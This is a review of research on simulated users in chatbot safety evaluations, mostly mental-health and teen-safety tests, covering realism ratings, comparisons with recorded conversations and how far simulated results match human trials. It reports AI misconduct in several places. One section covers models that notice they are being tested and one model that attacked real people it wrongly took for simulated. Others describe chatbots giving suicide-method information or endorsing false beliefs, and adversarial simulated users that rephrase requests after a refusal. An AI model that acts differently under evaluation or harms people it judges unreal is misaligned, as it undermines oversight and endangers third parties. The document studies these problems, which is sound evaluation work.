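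How clearly simulated patients communicate can have a large effect on a medical model's score. When *VeriSim* (2026) made simulated patients communicate less clearly, diagnostic accuracy fell from 78.4% to 62.8% for the medical model Meditron-70B and from 64.2% to 41.8% for the smaller BioMistral-7B. Human evaluators rated the conversations 4.05 out of 5 for realism. But the designers decide how unclear the patients are, and a good rating doesn't show that real patients would cause a drop of the same size. The same problem affects simulated users in a mental-health crisis, who can seem realistic without predicting results with real users.

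Shawon, Irbaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI*, varied how well simulated patients understand and use medical language. A patient with limited health literacy might say "talked to someone" where the medical record lists individual psychotherapy. The researchers used these patients to test a chatbot that helps choose an antidepressant. Its first guess at the medical term behind a patient's words was right 47.6% of the time for patients with limited literacy and 81.9% for the most proficient. Human reviewers confirmed that the simulated patients kept to their assigned profiles, so the result is a useful warning about vague wording, but it doesn't show how often real patients with limited literacy speak this way.

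Recorded conversations can help set such proportions. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes simulated users who reveal little, some or all of the relevant information in their first message. The probability of each level draws on annotations of 10,965 real users' conversations with general-purpose chatbots. In the report, the simulator produces training data, but the same approach could make simulated patients in a safety test start conversations more like real ones.

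How people misunderstand or disregard advice is harder to imitate. *DischargeBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer than most by testing what simulated patients have learned from a chatbot that explains their care after they leave hospital. Two emergency physicians talked to 48 of the simulated patients to check that they matched their assigned personality, education and memory. After each conversation with a chatbot, the simulated patient answers questions about the treatment plan. The best chatbot scored 0.72 out of 1. However, the simulated patient can consult the whole conversation while answering, unlike someone at home trying to remember a doctor's instructions. Jang and colleagues describe the score as a proxy rather than a measure of real learning, and recommend the test only for deciding which chatbots are ready for trials with people.

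## Clinicians' ratings of simulated users in mental-health safety tests

The participants in Bean and colleagues' trial only read about being ill, so bad advice could not harm them. A comparable trial on suicide risk would need suicidal participants, and some of them would receive the harmful answers that the trial was meant to detect. A trial with distressed teenagers would have the same problem. Yet about 1.2 million users a week already indicate a suicide plan or intent to ChatGPT, according to an OpenAI figure cited in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026).

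Researchers have language models play the vulnerable users. They can't check the simulated reactions against a trial with real users, so they ask clinicians how realistic the simulated users seem. The ratings range from middling to very good. But clinicians can judge whether a real person might write a certain message much more easily than they can judge how often real people would write it.

### How VERA-MH works

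Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026), in *VERA-MH*, describe an open-source test of how chatbots respond to users who may be at risk of suicide. The mental-health company Spring Health developed it. The developers decided against having people play the users, because this raises ethical questions of its own, costs a lot and is hard to do on a large scale. Their test has four steps:

1. **Persona.** There are 100 invented users, 30 each at high, medium and low risk of suicide and 10 at no risk. Each has other characteristics too, such as an age, a recent upset and a tendency to reveal or hide suicidal thoughts.
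2. **Conversation.** A language model plays the persona and talks to the chatbot for up to 30 turns. It can break off if it expects nothing more of use from the chatbot. The developers recommend two conversations per persona.
3. **Judging.** A second language model reads the conversation and answers up to 35 questions, most of them with yes or no. They cover whether the chatbot notices signs of risk, asks about them, guides the user to human help, is supportive and respects the limits of an AI. In each of these five areas, the questions about the most harmful failures come first, and the first failure found settles the rating.
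4. **Score.** A program calculates how often the chatbot received each rating in each area. The result is a table of 20 percentages, not a single number.

Suppose the judge finds no sign of suicide risk in 20 of 200 conversations, and in 45 of the other 180 the chatbot fails to ask about suicidal thoughts when it should. For that area, VERA-MH would report 10% of conversations as not relevant and 25% of the rest as having a high potential for harm. Both figures depend on the simulated users. A conversation is counted as not relevant if a high-risk persona never hints at the risk, while a persona who announces it in the first message gives the chatbot an easy case.

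The first simulated users were unconvincing in ways similar to the simulated customers. They wrote several paragraphs in perfect grammar, put their moods between asterisks and thanked the chatbot profusely. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) also describes an early version as too direct and forthcoming. The developers rewrote the instructions in response.

### The 2026 validation

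Bentley and colleagues tested an earlier version of VERA-MH with ten personas. Three language models each played every persona once with each of three chatbots, for a total of 90 conversations. Six clinicians from Spring Health read the conversations, with three reading each one.

The clinicians' main task was to check the automated judge. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, the clinicians' safety ratings agreed with one another at 0.77, and the judge's ratings agreed with the clinicians' consensus at 0.81. The judge can therefore substitute fairly well for these clinicians. But they and the judge rated the same simulated transcripts, and could have agreed just as closely even if no real user wrote like the simulated ones.

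The clinicians also estimated each simulated user's suicide risk and openness, without being told what the persona specified. One of the six had helped write the personas, so the researchers excluded that clinician's answers from this part.

Clinicians' risk estimates matched the intended level in 71.6% of 208 ratings. In 53 of the 59 mismatches, the clinician saw less risk than the persona was supposed to have. The test may therefore contain fewer severe cases than its designers planned. Some of these mismatches could also result from realistic simulation, because a persona who hides suicidal thoughts should seem less at risk to someone who sees only the transcript.

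Clinicians identified openness much less accurately. Their estimates matched the intended level (low, moderate or high) in only 36.5% of 178 ratings. They chose "low" and "high" 27% of the time each and "moderate" 45% of the time, so choices unrelated to the personas would match between 27% and 45% of the time, depending on how common each intended level was. The result is therefore hard to distinguish from chance. In 25 of the 113 mismatches, the clinician chose the opposite end of the scale.

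The errors went in both directions about equally often, so the simulated users were not much more open overall than intended. The bigger problem is that the labels don't reliably show which users are guarded. Guarded users are the hardest for a chatbot to help, and a developer may want to know how much worse it does with them. If many personas labeled "guarded" talk freely and many labeled "open" don't, the chatbot will seem to do almost equally well with both groups, even if real guarded users fare far worse.

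The clinicians rated how realistic the simulated users were, giving them an average of 3.43 out of 5 as people with mental-health concerns and 2.89 for how they communicated. The communication score ranged from 2.52 when Claude Opus 4.1 played the user to 3.21 when Gemini 3 did. In informal comments, the clinicians identified repetition as the least realistic behaviour. The developers have since made the simulated users remember what they said earlier, which seems to have reduced the repetition, but these ratings apply only to the older version.

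### Higher ratings for single messages

In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) obtained much better ratings in an audit of nine chatbots. They combined five psychological vulnerabilities, such as depression and mania, with six things a user might want, such as reassurance or approval of a risky plan. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the resulting 30 users in 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges. An automated judge scored how concerning the chatbots' behaviour was on a scale of 1 to 10.

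The researchers then recruited 27 doctors online and asked whether they could imagine a real person saying such things to a chatbot. The average answer was 4.15 out of 5. The doctors chose the top category, "Reads as genuine", in 44% of the 488 ratings and the lowest, "Clearly artificial", in 1%.

However, each doctor saw only one user message and the chatbot's reply, so they couldn't tell when a user was repeating earlier messages, the fault that the VERA-MH clinicians noticed most. The doctors may also have been less familiar with psychiatric patients, since none of the ten who named a specialty was a psychiatrist.

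*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used clinicians' ratings to choose the language model that would play its simulated users. The study tested 18 chatbots in 32,555 conversations with simulated teenagers aged 13 to 17, based on scenarios that clinicians had written. The researchers tried seven models as the teenager and shortlisted GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.4 Mini. Four clinicians read ten conversations, five with each model, without knowing which model was which. Each model received 12 ratings. The clinicians rated Terra "very realistic", the top rating, seven times and Mini four times. Nearly all the other ratings were one step lower, and only Mini received a "mixed" rating.

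The researchers' choice of Terra was reasonable, but the comparison is only weak evidence that it was more realistic than the alternative. If both were equally realistic, a gap of at least three "very realistic" ratings would still occur about 40% of the time. No teenagers checked the messages, although they would probably be better than clinicians at noticing when a message sounds like an adult imitating a teenager.

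In *SimAI* (Li, Narang and colleagues, 2026), 30 mental-health professionals and trainees each wrote a patient profile for a condition they knew well, then spent 15 minutes interviewing each of four simulators playing that patient. The researchers' own simulator, which models how a patient's thoughts, feelings and behaviour affect one another, scored 4.60 out of 5 for authenticity but only 3.87 for staying in role, compared with 4.47 for the best of the other three.

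| Study | Raters | What they judged | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belli and colleagues (2025) | 15 clinicians | Whole conversations | 4.1 out of 5 |
| Bentley and colleagues | 5 clinicians | Whole conversations | 3.43 and 2.89 out of 5 |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | 27 doctors | Single exchanges | 4.15 out of 5 |
| Mock and colleagues | 4 clinicians | Whole conversations | "Very realistic" in 11 of 24 ratings |
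| Li and colleagues | 30 professionals and trainees | Their own interviews | 4.60 out of 5 |

These scores can't be used to rank the simulators, because the studies used different raters, questions and material. VERA-MH scored 4.1 in its first check, then 3.43 and 2.89 in the next. None of the studies included messages from real users among the simulated ones, so nobody knows how a real person would have scored.

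### Plausible reactions and typical ones

A safety test can measure the wrong failure rate even if every simulated conversation seems realistic. Suppose a chatbot tells a lonely user not to bother with friends, because it is always there to talk. The user might thank it and carry on, object, or close the app, and a clinician could reasonably call any of these reactions realistic. But if simulated users object nine times out of ten and real users only twice, the chatbot will get many more chances to correct itself in the test than it would with real users.

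Clinicians may judge realism against the wrong kind of conversation. Belli and colleagues warn in their 2026 paper that the right standard of comparison is unclear. Clinicians may know transcripts of talk therapy best, but people are usually much more direct with a chatbot than with a therapist. A clinician could therefore mark down a blunt message that a real user would send, or approve of one that would be realistic only in therapy. So the 2.89 for communication could be too low, and the higher scores elsewhere too high. The developers also suggested in 2025 that language models may fail to capture the shame and stigma that many people feel when they seek help.

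Li and colleagues' participants interviewed the simulated patient, which is a better check on its reactions than reading a transcript because the interviewer can see how it responds to an unexpected question. But these interviewers acted like therapists and did not give harmful advice to see whether the patient would follow it. Li and colleagues distinguish realism from psychological validity and from usefulness, and note that safety estimates depend on how valid the simulator is.

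### How much the reactions change the score

Mock and colleagues measured this directly by copying a conversation at a chosen point and continuing each copy with a different reaction. For example, after a chatbot declined to diagnose the teenager, the teenager accepted this in one copy and pushed back emotionally in another.

When the simulated teenager pushed back, chatbots wrongly gave a mental-health diagnosis 11.8 percentage points more often. They also wrongly gave help with substance misuse 11.9 points more often and personal medication advice 9.7 points more often. Chatbots failed the criterion about emotional dependence 17.6 points more often when the teenager turned down outside help than when the teenager accepted it. The chatbots had no special instructions about teenagers in these tests.

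Suppose a chatbot fails in 40% of conversations when the teenager accepts a limit and 52% when the teenager pushes back. If half of the simulated teenagers push back, the measured failure rate is 46%. The true rate would be about 41% if one in ten real teenagers pushed back, and about 51% if nine in ten did. Mock and colleagues assigned the reactions to compare them, so their results don't show what share of real teenagers push back. A five-point error would hardly change a developer's opinion of this chatbot, but it would matter a great deal for one that seldom fails.

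Weilnhammer and colleagues similarly found that the chatbot's replies depended on the user's words. In around 500 conversations, they located the first seriously concerning reply and rewrote the user message before it to put less pressure on the chatbot. They then had the chatbot answer both versions afresh, and its answers to the rewritten messages were less concerning. Regression to the mean can't explain the difference, because they regenerated the answers to the original messages too.

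The simulated users in this audit were not meant to behave typically. Claude was told to stay in character but also to plan messages likely to make the chatbot fail, and it could end the conversation once the chatbot failed. Weilnhammer and colleagues describe their findings as a "risk floor", since 30 invented users can't represent everybody with a mental illness. That description fits the range of possible failures but not their frequency, because real users who aren't trying to make the chatbot fail may encounter these failures less often.

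The scores also depend on which models play the user and the judge. When GPT-5 replaced the Claude models in both roles, the average score for concerning behaviour by Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safest chatbot in the audit, rose from 1.02 to 1.9. The researchers point out that this is still below the next-best chatbot's 3.02, but that score came from the original simulated user and judge and might also have risen with GPT-5.

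### Answers that are dangerous whatever the user does next

Defenders of these tests can reply that some answers need fixing regardless of how a real user would react. In the VERA-MH validation, the automated judge faulted chatbots in 11 of the 90 conversations for not giving a specific 24-hour crisis service. In two, it found that the chatbot had shared information about possible suicide methods.

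This argument requires only that a real person could have written the messages that led to the answer. Realism ratings are best at measuring this, so the doctors' realism rating of 4.15 is good evidence here. The simulated users were trying to provoke failures, but that matters little because some real users will happen to write similar things.

The argument applies only to failures that appear in a test. A chatbot that gives no dangerous answers in the test conversations might still give one to a kind of user the test left out. VERA-MH's ten original personas, for example, included nobody under 18.

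It also assumes that people can agree on which answers are dangerous. The VERA-MH clinicians disagreed about a quarter of the time, even after training. In the most common disagreement, one saw a high potential for harm where another saw best practice. In the audit, the correlation between two doctors' safety ratings of the same exchange was only 0.41.

Some harms also build up slowly from answers that would be fine on their own. Reassuring an anxious person once is kind, but someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder may keep asking for the same reassurance, and each answer can strengthen the compulsion. Weilnhammer and colleagues designed their audit largely to find such patterns. These harms depend on what the user does after each answer, so a simulated user who reacts unrealistically can hide the problem or create one that real users wouldn't have.

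This difficulty matters less when comparing two versions of the same chatbot. Mock and colleagues ran their scenarios with and without an instruction telling the chatbot that the user was a teenager and how to keep teenagers safe. With the instruction, the overall failure rate fell from 43.3% to 24.9%, and all 18 chatbots improved. Real teenagers might produce different percentages, but they would have to react very differently from the simulated ones to reverse such a consistent improvement. One of the most serious failures was just as common with the instruction as without it: chatbots failed to respond properly 52% of the time when a teenager showed indirect signs of suicide risk.

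### Chatbots that suspect a test

A chatbot that detects a simulated user may behave more carefully than it would with a real one, which would make it look safer than it is. Weilnhammer and colleagues found no case in which a chatbot recognised that it was in an audit, but this finding covers only what the chatbots wrote, and a model can detect a test without mentioning it. Even if doctors can't tell a simulated message from a real one, a language model might be able to.

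Newer models may be more suspicious than the nine in the audit. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models often suspected they were being tested, though in a different kind of evaluation, which looked for misaligned behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a 2026 blog post by cheema, cites Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, the model's internal activity linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made. As cheema points out, Anthropic says little about whether this made the model behave better or worse.

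In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied a cybersecurity test in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In replications of the test, the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. A chatbot that wrongly concluded a suicidal user was simulated might take less care. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model believed that nobody was real.

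## Simulated users compared with recorded conversations and instructions

Records of real conversations, unlike clinicians' ratings, show how often people write a certain kind of message. Public collections make this easy to study. The best known is WildChat, which contains more than a million conversations between people and ChatGPT. Researchers take the task from a recorded conversation, have a simulated user attempt it, and compare the simulated user with the real one.

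### Turning conversations into distributions

Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, compared 24 simulators with 5,000 WildChat conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing. Their method has five steps:

1. A language model summarises what the user in each recorded conversation wanted.
2. The simulator receives this goal and pursues it in a conversation with a chatbot, which is the same for all simulators.
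3. A language model describes how the user behaved in each conversation, real or simulated. The description covers six aspects, such as how users make requests and respond to answers.
4. A program converts the descriptions into lists of numbers and sorts similar ones into 500 groups.
5. The researchers compare the share of real users in each group with the share of simulated users.

Suppose there are only three groups, with these invented shares.

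| Kind of user | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Gives short orders | 50% | 10% |
| Explains the task in detail | 40% | 50% |
| Chats and says thank you | 10% | 40% |

The total variation distance is half the sum of the differences, (40 + 10 + 30)/2, or 40%. That is the share of simulated users who would have to move to another group for the distributions to match. Mehri and colleagues mainly use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both distributions with their average:

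JS = ½ · Σ p · log₂(p/m) + ½ · Σ q · log₂(q/m)

Here p is a group's share of real users, q is its share of simulated users, m is the average of the two, and Σ means the sum over all groups. The averages in the example are 30%, 45% and 25%. The first sum is 0.5 · log₂(0.5/0.3) + 0.4 · log₂(0.4/0.45) + 0.1 · log₂(0.1/0.25), or 0.17. The second is 0.19, so the divergence is 0.18. Identical distributions give 0, and distributions with no group in common give 1.

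Two samples of real users also differ a little. To measure this, the researchers matched each recorded conversation with one in which someone else had a similar goal. The table shows the divergence from real users for a few of the simulators. (The scale depends on the base of the logarithm, so these figures may not be comparable with the 0.18.)

| User | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
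| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| UserLM-8B | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.427 | 0.613 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.608 | 0.660 |

Even the best simulator's divergence is about nine times the baseline for coding and 20 times for writing. The best simulator for writing, UserLM-8B, was trained on WildChat, and its training data may have included some of the test conversations.

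On the coding tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro was about as likely as people to ask for alternatives, reject solutions and point out errors. It rarely wrote terse commands, as many people do, and it added greetings and thanks that they leave out. How often a simulated user rejects solutions probably matters more for a safety test than whether it says thanks.

Many of the simulators resembled one another much more than they resembled people. The divergence between two simulators was below 0.10 in 30% of comparisons. Agreement between simulators is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot's score is right. Divergence from people fell slightly, to 0.226 for coding and 0.459 for writing, when Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 each played some of the users.

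The size of the gap also depends on what researchers compare. When Mehri and colleagues compared the raw text of conversations instead of descriptions of behaviour, all the simulators looked close to real users, because people and simulators with the same task use many of the same words.

### Longer messages and more praise

*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared seven simulators with about 1,000 recorded conversations in 16 areas, from cybersecurity to songwriting. The researchers measured eight features separately, including message length, feedback, emotion and personal information. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation. GPT-4o mini wrote 418 when told only to be a human user, and GPT-5.2 wrote 2,102 when also given a persona tailored to the task. Simulated users praised the chatbot much more often than real users did and revealed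 more about their relationships and plans. Tailored personas increased this oversharing in all three models tested with and without them.

Liu and colleagues conclude that such users may make a chatbot look more capable than it is. They did not measure the chatbot's performance, but their conclusion is consistent with the trial by Zhou and colleagues, in which an agent succeeded more often with most simulated customers than with people.

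The finding that simulated users write too much depends on which recordings they are compared with. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, people wrote about 21 words per message. In *Controllable User Simulation* (2026), which also uses WildChat, they wrote 113, while simulators following written prompts wrote only 68 to 92. Long passages pasted into the chat might explain the difference. The 1,000 conversations also include only users who sent at least four messages about one task, so the human baseline leaves out people who gave up earlier.

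### Language models as judges of human likeness

Researchers can also ask a language model which user seems human. *MIRRORBENCH* (Hathidara, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested six simulators this way, using 795 recorded conversations. In one of its tests, the model sees a real and a simulated conversation without labels and picks the user who sounds more human. If the model cannot tell the two apart, it should pick the simulated user about half the time.

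Some simulators won more often than that. In a set of conversations about clarifying a search, Claude 4 Sonnet played the user and also judged whether the simulated or the real user sounded more human. It chose the simulated user 62% of the time when the simulator had received a description of the real person's intentions and manner. When the simulator received only a short topic phrase, it won 84% of the time, but on another test it was slightly less like the person it was replacing. A simulator that is judged more human than real people is evidently matching the judge's idea of a person.

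When GPT-4o played the user, its average similarity to real users ranged from about 0.45 to 0.81 out of 1, depending on which model was judging. As judges, GPT-4o and GPT-5 tended to prefer GPT-4o's simulated users to real people, while Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro did not. Hathidara and colleagues also had people rate some of the conversations. The human ratings showed moderate to good agreement with Claude's, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.70. But these raters, like the clinicians, were judging how a transcript reads.

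Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *RealUserSim*, report a much worse match. They had GPT-4o simulate the users in 600 WildChat conversations, giving it their tasks but no other information about them. GPT-4o also judged whether each simulated user matched the real one. The simulated users matched in only 6% to 8% of cases on temperament, writing style, way of sharing information and pacing, but in 93% of cases on technical knowledge.

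The 6–8% figure comes from a single model that both simulated the users and judged the results. It also measures resemblance to one particular person, so the other 92–94% of simulated users did not necessarily seem artificial. Even two conversations by the same person would not always match.

Zhu and colleagues then gave the simulator a profile of each user's habits, with up to 15 instructions and, where possible, examples from the user's other conversations. The match on the four aspects rose to between 26% and 39%. The profiles preserved habits that GPT-4o otherwise removed. For example, one student wrote "can u list three things that the government does". Without the profile, this became a polite request beginning "Hi there!", but with the profile it became "hey can u tell me 3 things".

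### Exaggerated instructions

Test designers often describe a user's mood or manner in a few words, as in Mei Davis's instructions to be sad but very brief. Zhu and colleagues found that some simulators exaggerate such instructions, but others do not. When told to be "extremely distraught", Llama 3 70B added stage directions about sobbing and choking back tears, while GPT-4o wrote, "I'm really upset right now." GPT-5 mini's messages averaged 1,218 characters with the instructions about manner and 514 without them, and words expressing frustration were about eight times as common with the instructions. GPT-4o's choice of words hardly changed.

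Removing these instructions from τ-bench also raised a GPT-4.1 agent's average success rate across six simulators from 61.4% to 68.4% on the retail tasks, while its rate on the airline tasks stayed about the same. Zhu and colleagues attribute the retail increase to removing artificial difficulty that the instructions had created. But the largest increase, from 60.5% to 77.2%, came with GPT-4o as the simulator, and it had exaggerated the least. A language model separated the instructions about manner from the rest of each task, so the editing may also have made some tasks easier.

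Adding real users' profiles then lowered the average success rate by about 3 points in both domains. The effect ranged from a 15.5-point loss to a 7.3-point gain, both with the same simulator but in different domains, so average changes this small could be due to chance.

Two of the failed conversations are more informative. In one, the customer wanted to cancel two reservations, but a simulator with a terse profile told the agent to cancel the reservations "as listed", and the agent cancelled four. A real customer might well cause the same mistake. In the other, the customer was supposed to insist on a refund five times and then give up without cancelling, but a simulator with a hesitant profile agreed to cancel at the first attempt. It may have sounded like a real person, but it did not follow the test's instructions.

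### Following the benchmark's instructions

Jain and Sandhu measure role adherence, which is whether a simulator follows the private instructions a test gives its simulated user. They deliberately do not measure human likeness. A simulator can follow every instruction in language no customer would use, and one that sounds natural can still ask for the wrong thing.

They tested seven simulators on 375 tasks from the τ-bench family. For each task, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote four to eight criteria based on the user's instructions and later checked the conversations against them. A simulator passed only if it met every criterion that applied. Gemini 3.5 Flash did best, passing 86% of the time, while GPT-5.4 mini passed 60%.

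The most common failure was giving information too early. The instructions tell the simulated user to wait until the agent asks, but one phone customer gave a name and number in the first message. There were 480 failures of this kind, compared with 134 in which the simulator strayed from its goal.

Early disclosure is hard to detect from the agent's score because the score depends mainly on the final result. Suppose an agent has to ask for a phone number, look up the account and change the customer's plan. If the customer gives the number unprompted, the agent still changes the plan and succeeds, but the test no longer shows whether the agent would have asked. In successful conversations, agents made about one fewer tool call when the customer had disclosed something early. Agents' success rate was only 4 points lower on average with early disclosure, but 52 points lower when the customer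 strayed from the goal.

A good score for the agent is weak evidence that the simulator followed its instructions. In 24% of the successful conversations, the simulator had broken at least one instruction. On the telecom tasks, the agent succeeded 94.7% of the time with either Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1 mini as the customer, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed its role in 47% of conversations and GPT-4.1 mini in 74%. This matters for safety if the step the agent misses is a safeguard. For example, if every simulated caller volunteers their identity details, the test cannot catch an agent that fails to verify them.

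The adherence scores are probably somewhat too high. The simulator failed to take a required action on its phone in 54 telecom conversations, but it still met all of Claude's criteria in 23 of them. One simulator said it was turning off airplane mode but never did.

A simulator that followed its instructions perfectly would still not be realistic. The benchmark's designers made the rule that it must wait to be asked for information, but some real customers open with their name and number. People also misread instructions and forget details, which a perfectly obedient simulator would never do. Developers therefore have to check whether the simulator follows its instructions, to know that a test exercises the intended skill, and whether it behaves like real people, to know how often the agent would fail with the public.

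### Matching individual people

Comparing distributions can also miss errors about individuals. If a simulator swapped the moods of an angry user whose app is broken and a cheerful user whose app works, the overall shares of angry and cheerful users would stay the same.

In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) compared individual people with simulations of them. Forty people each used Amazon's assistant Rufus for two shopping tasks, such as finding a chair or an outfit for a wedding. The researchers then gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a description of each person, based on a long survey, and had it repeat the tasks as that person's "digital twin".

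The twins took about as many turns as the people and usually made the same decision about whether to buy something, with an F1 score of 0.9 out of 1. That score is less impressive than it sounds, because the instructions encouraged buying, and if people bought something in 82% of the sessions, a twin that always bought something would also score 0.9. Only about 2% of the twins chose the same product as their human counterpart, and the steps they took to choose it had little in common with the person's. The same person might also choose a different chair a week later, so it is hard to say how bad 2% is.

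*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* tested whether measures of realism can detect when a simulated user stops representing the right person. The researchers altered simulated users in ten ways, for example by changing their goal, removing their requirements or telling them to approve broken work. Three existing sets of measures each detected only five or six of these changes. Their combined scores even ranked the users who approved broken work above the unaltered ones. The researchers' own measures, which also check each user's goal, requirements and manner, detected all ten, but they designed these to fill gaps they had found in the others.

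### Reactions at the same point in a conversation

For a safety test, what simulated users object to matters more than how often they object. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, selected about 1,800 WildChat conversations in which the chatbot clearly disagreed or agreed with a position the user had stated. A simulator, GPT-6 Luna, read each conversation up to that point and wrote the user's next message. The table shows how often real and simulated users pushed back, in per cent. A language model judged whether the chatbot was right.

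| Chatbot's reply | Real users | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Disagrees and is right | 19.3 | 21.1 |
| Disagrees and is wrong | 23.8 | 48.8 |
| Agrees and is right | 7.2 | 16.2 |
| Agrees and is wrong | 12.2 | 58.1 |

Real users mostly objected when the chatbot disagreed with them, while the simulator mostly objected when the chatbot was wrong, even if the chatbot was agreeing with the user's own mistake. In one conversation, the user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the chatbot agreed with part of the reasoning. The real user then repeated the argument, but the simulator explained why the argument was mistaken.

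When a chatbot endorses a false belief, the simulated user is nearly five times as likely as a real one to object, which gives the chatbot a chance to correct itself. This could make a flattering chatbot look safer than it is if the test scores the whole conversation, though it would not affect a test that counts the first bad answer.

Other simulators have different faults. When the chatbot disagreed, Claude Opus 5.5 changed how often it objected about as much as people did, but it objected more than twice as often overall. A language model labelled all the reactions, and some were hard to classify. For example, GPT-6 Luna often restated its request after a disagreement instead of objecting. If all these replies count as pushback, its response to disagreement is about as strong as people's. Its tendency to object to errors remained under every definition of pushback that Huang tried.

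### How the same user would have answered a different chatbot

A recorded conversation is a reliable guide only to the user's next message. Once the simulated user writes something different, the chatbot answers differently, and the real user's later messages respond to things nobody said in the new conversation. Replaying a recording of a pedestrian causes the same problem when a robot departs from the recording.

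Some researchers avoid this by making the simulated user's conversation partner follow the recorded conversation. Hathidara and colleagues gave the chatbot the original conversation so that it would take the same path. In *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional*, virtual patients answer a clinician's recorded questions one after another. If a patient mentions a fever early, the clinician may still ask about it three questions later. Using recorded questions makes the messages easy to compare, but it hides how the early mention would have changed the conversation.

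Other researchers let the new conversation develop freely, so any difference between simulated and real users could come from the chatbot. The people in Mehri and colleagues' recordings talked to ChatGPT, while the simulated users talked to Qwen3.5-122B. The simulated users may have given more thanks partly because they were reasonably responding to better answers. The baseline of other real users doesn't account for this, because they talked to ChatGPT too.

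Comparing different people in the records only partly solves the problem. In Huang's data, 20.5% of users pushed back after the chatbot disagreed with them and 8.2% after it agreed. But stubborn users may be more likely to state opinions that a chatbot disputes, so part of the difference may come from who they are rather than what the chatbot said. To separate the two, researchers would have to randomize whether the chatbot disagrees and see how real people respond.

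## Combining simulation with trials on people

Trials with people can show how often real people would react in a certain way to a new system, which simulation and recordings do not. Cost and risk limit the number of trials, so developers have to decide which questions to leave to simulation and how to use a few human trials to check and correct the answers.

### Where simulation is most useful

Simulation is cheap enough to compare many systems. In *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025), a conversation in which a person wrote a document with a chatbot cost about $6.50, and a simulated one cost about $0.10. A developer needs roughly 1,500 conversations with each of two agents to tell a 60% success rate from a 65% one. At those prices, the comparison would cost about $19,000 with people and $300 in simulation.

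Simulated users can also search for failures. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), a language model plays a user with a hidden adversarial goal and adapts its messages to each chatbot's replies for up to six turns. If a chatbot refuses a blunt request, the simulated user may try a subtler one. This can reveal failures that wouldn't appear in a few hundred ordinary conversations, but it can't measure how often the public would encounter them.

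*User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) points out that simulated users also make experiments reproducible. Hathidara and colleagues mention stress tests that are infeasible with human participants. It would be too dangerous, for instance, to have a real child run in front of an untested delivery robot 500 times.

### Agreement with human ratings

A comparison using simulated users is only useful if people would reach a similar verdict. Dou and colleagues tested this with nine chatbots and 107 people, who held 909 conversations. Each person chose a maths problem or a writing topic, worked on it with one of the chatbots and rated the chatbot from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played the same users with the same tasks and also rated the chatbots. In some versions, it received a profile of the person's habits, such as message length and how often they asked for clarification.

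The table shows the rank correlation between human and simulated ratings, which is 1 if both give the same order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Each of the 27 groups combines one chatbot with one difficulty level or document type.

| Ratings compared across | Tutoring, no profile | Tutoring, profile | Writing, no profile | Writing, profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single conversations | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
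| 27 groups | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Nine chatbots | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

Dou and colleagues emphasise the results for the 27 groups, but a developer choosing a chatbot needs the last row. For tutoring, the simulation ranked the chatbots almost as people did, even without profiles. For writing, the two rankings agreed poorly. However, people rated seven of the nine writing chatbots between 8.45 and 8.82, with 51 conversations each, so the human order may be partly due to chance. The worst chatbot scored 5.92. The ordinary correlation, which takes the size of the differences into account, was 0.93, so the simulation evidently identified the worst chatbot but could not put the close ones in order. A developer could therefore use it to discard bad candidates early, but not to choose between two good ones.

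The agreement might be lower with new users. Dou and colleagues extracted each profile from the same conversation whose rating the simulation then had to match, and they used the same data to choose the best kind of profile. Hathidara and colleagues also call the two tasks narrow. People rated how helpful the chatbots were, which may not be a good guide to how safe they are.

### Attempts to make simulated users more realistic

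An obvious fix is to tell the simulator how it differs from people. Zhou and colleagues tried this on 50 of their customer-service tasks, using a new prompt that told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors.

| Measure | People | Standard prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
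| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages expressing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| User-Sim Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |
| Calibration error (points) | – | 18 | 29 |

The simulator became less polite, as intended, but it now expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did. It also showed less emotion, although the prompt had asked for frustration. The agent's success rates with the simulator moved further from its success rates with people. Zhou and colleagues conclude that bringing some habits closer to people's can push others further away. Because the experiment was so small, they don't conclude that prompting can't work.

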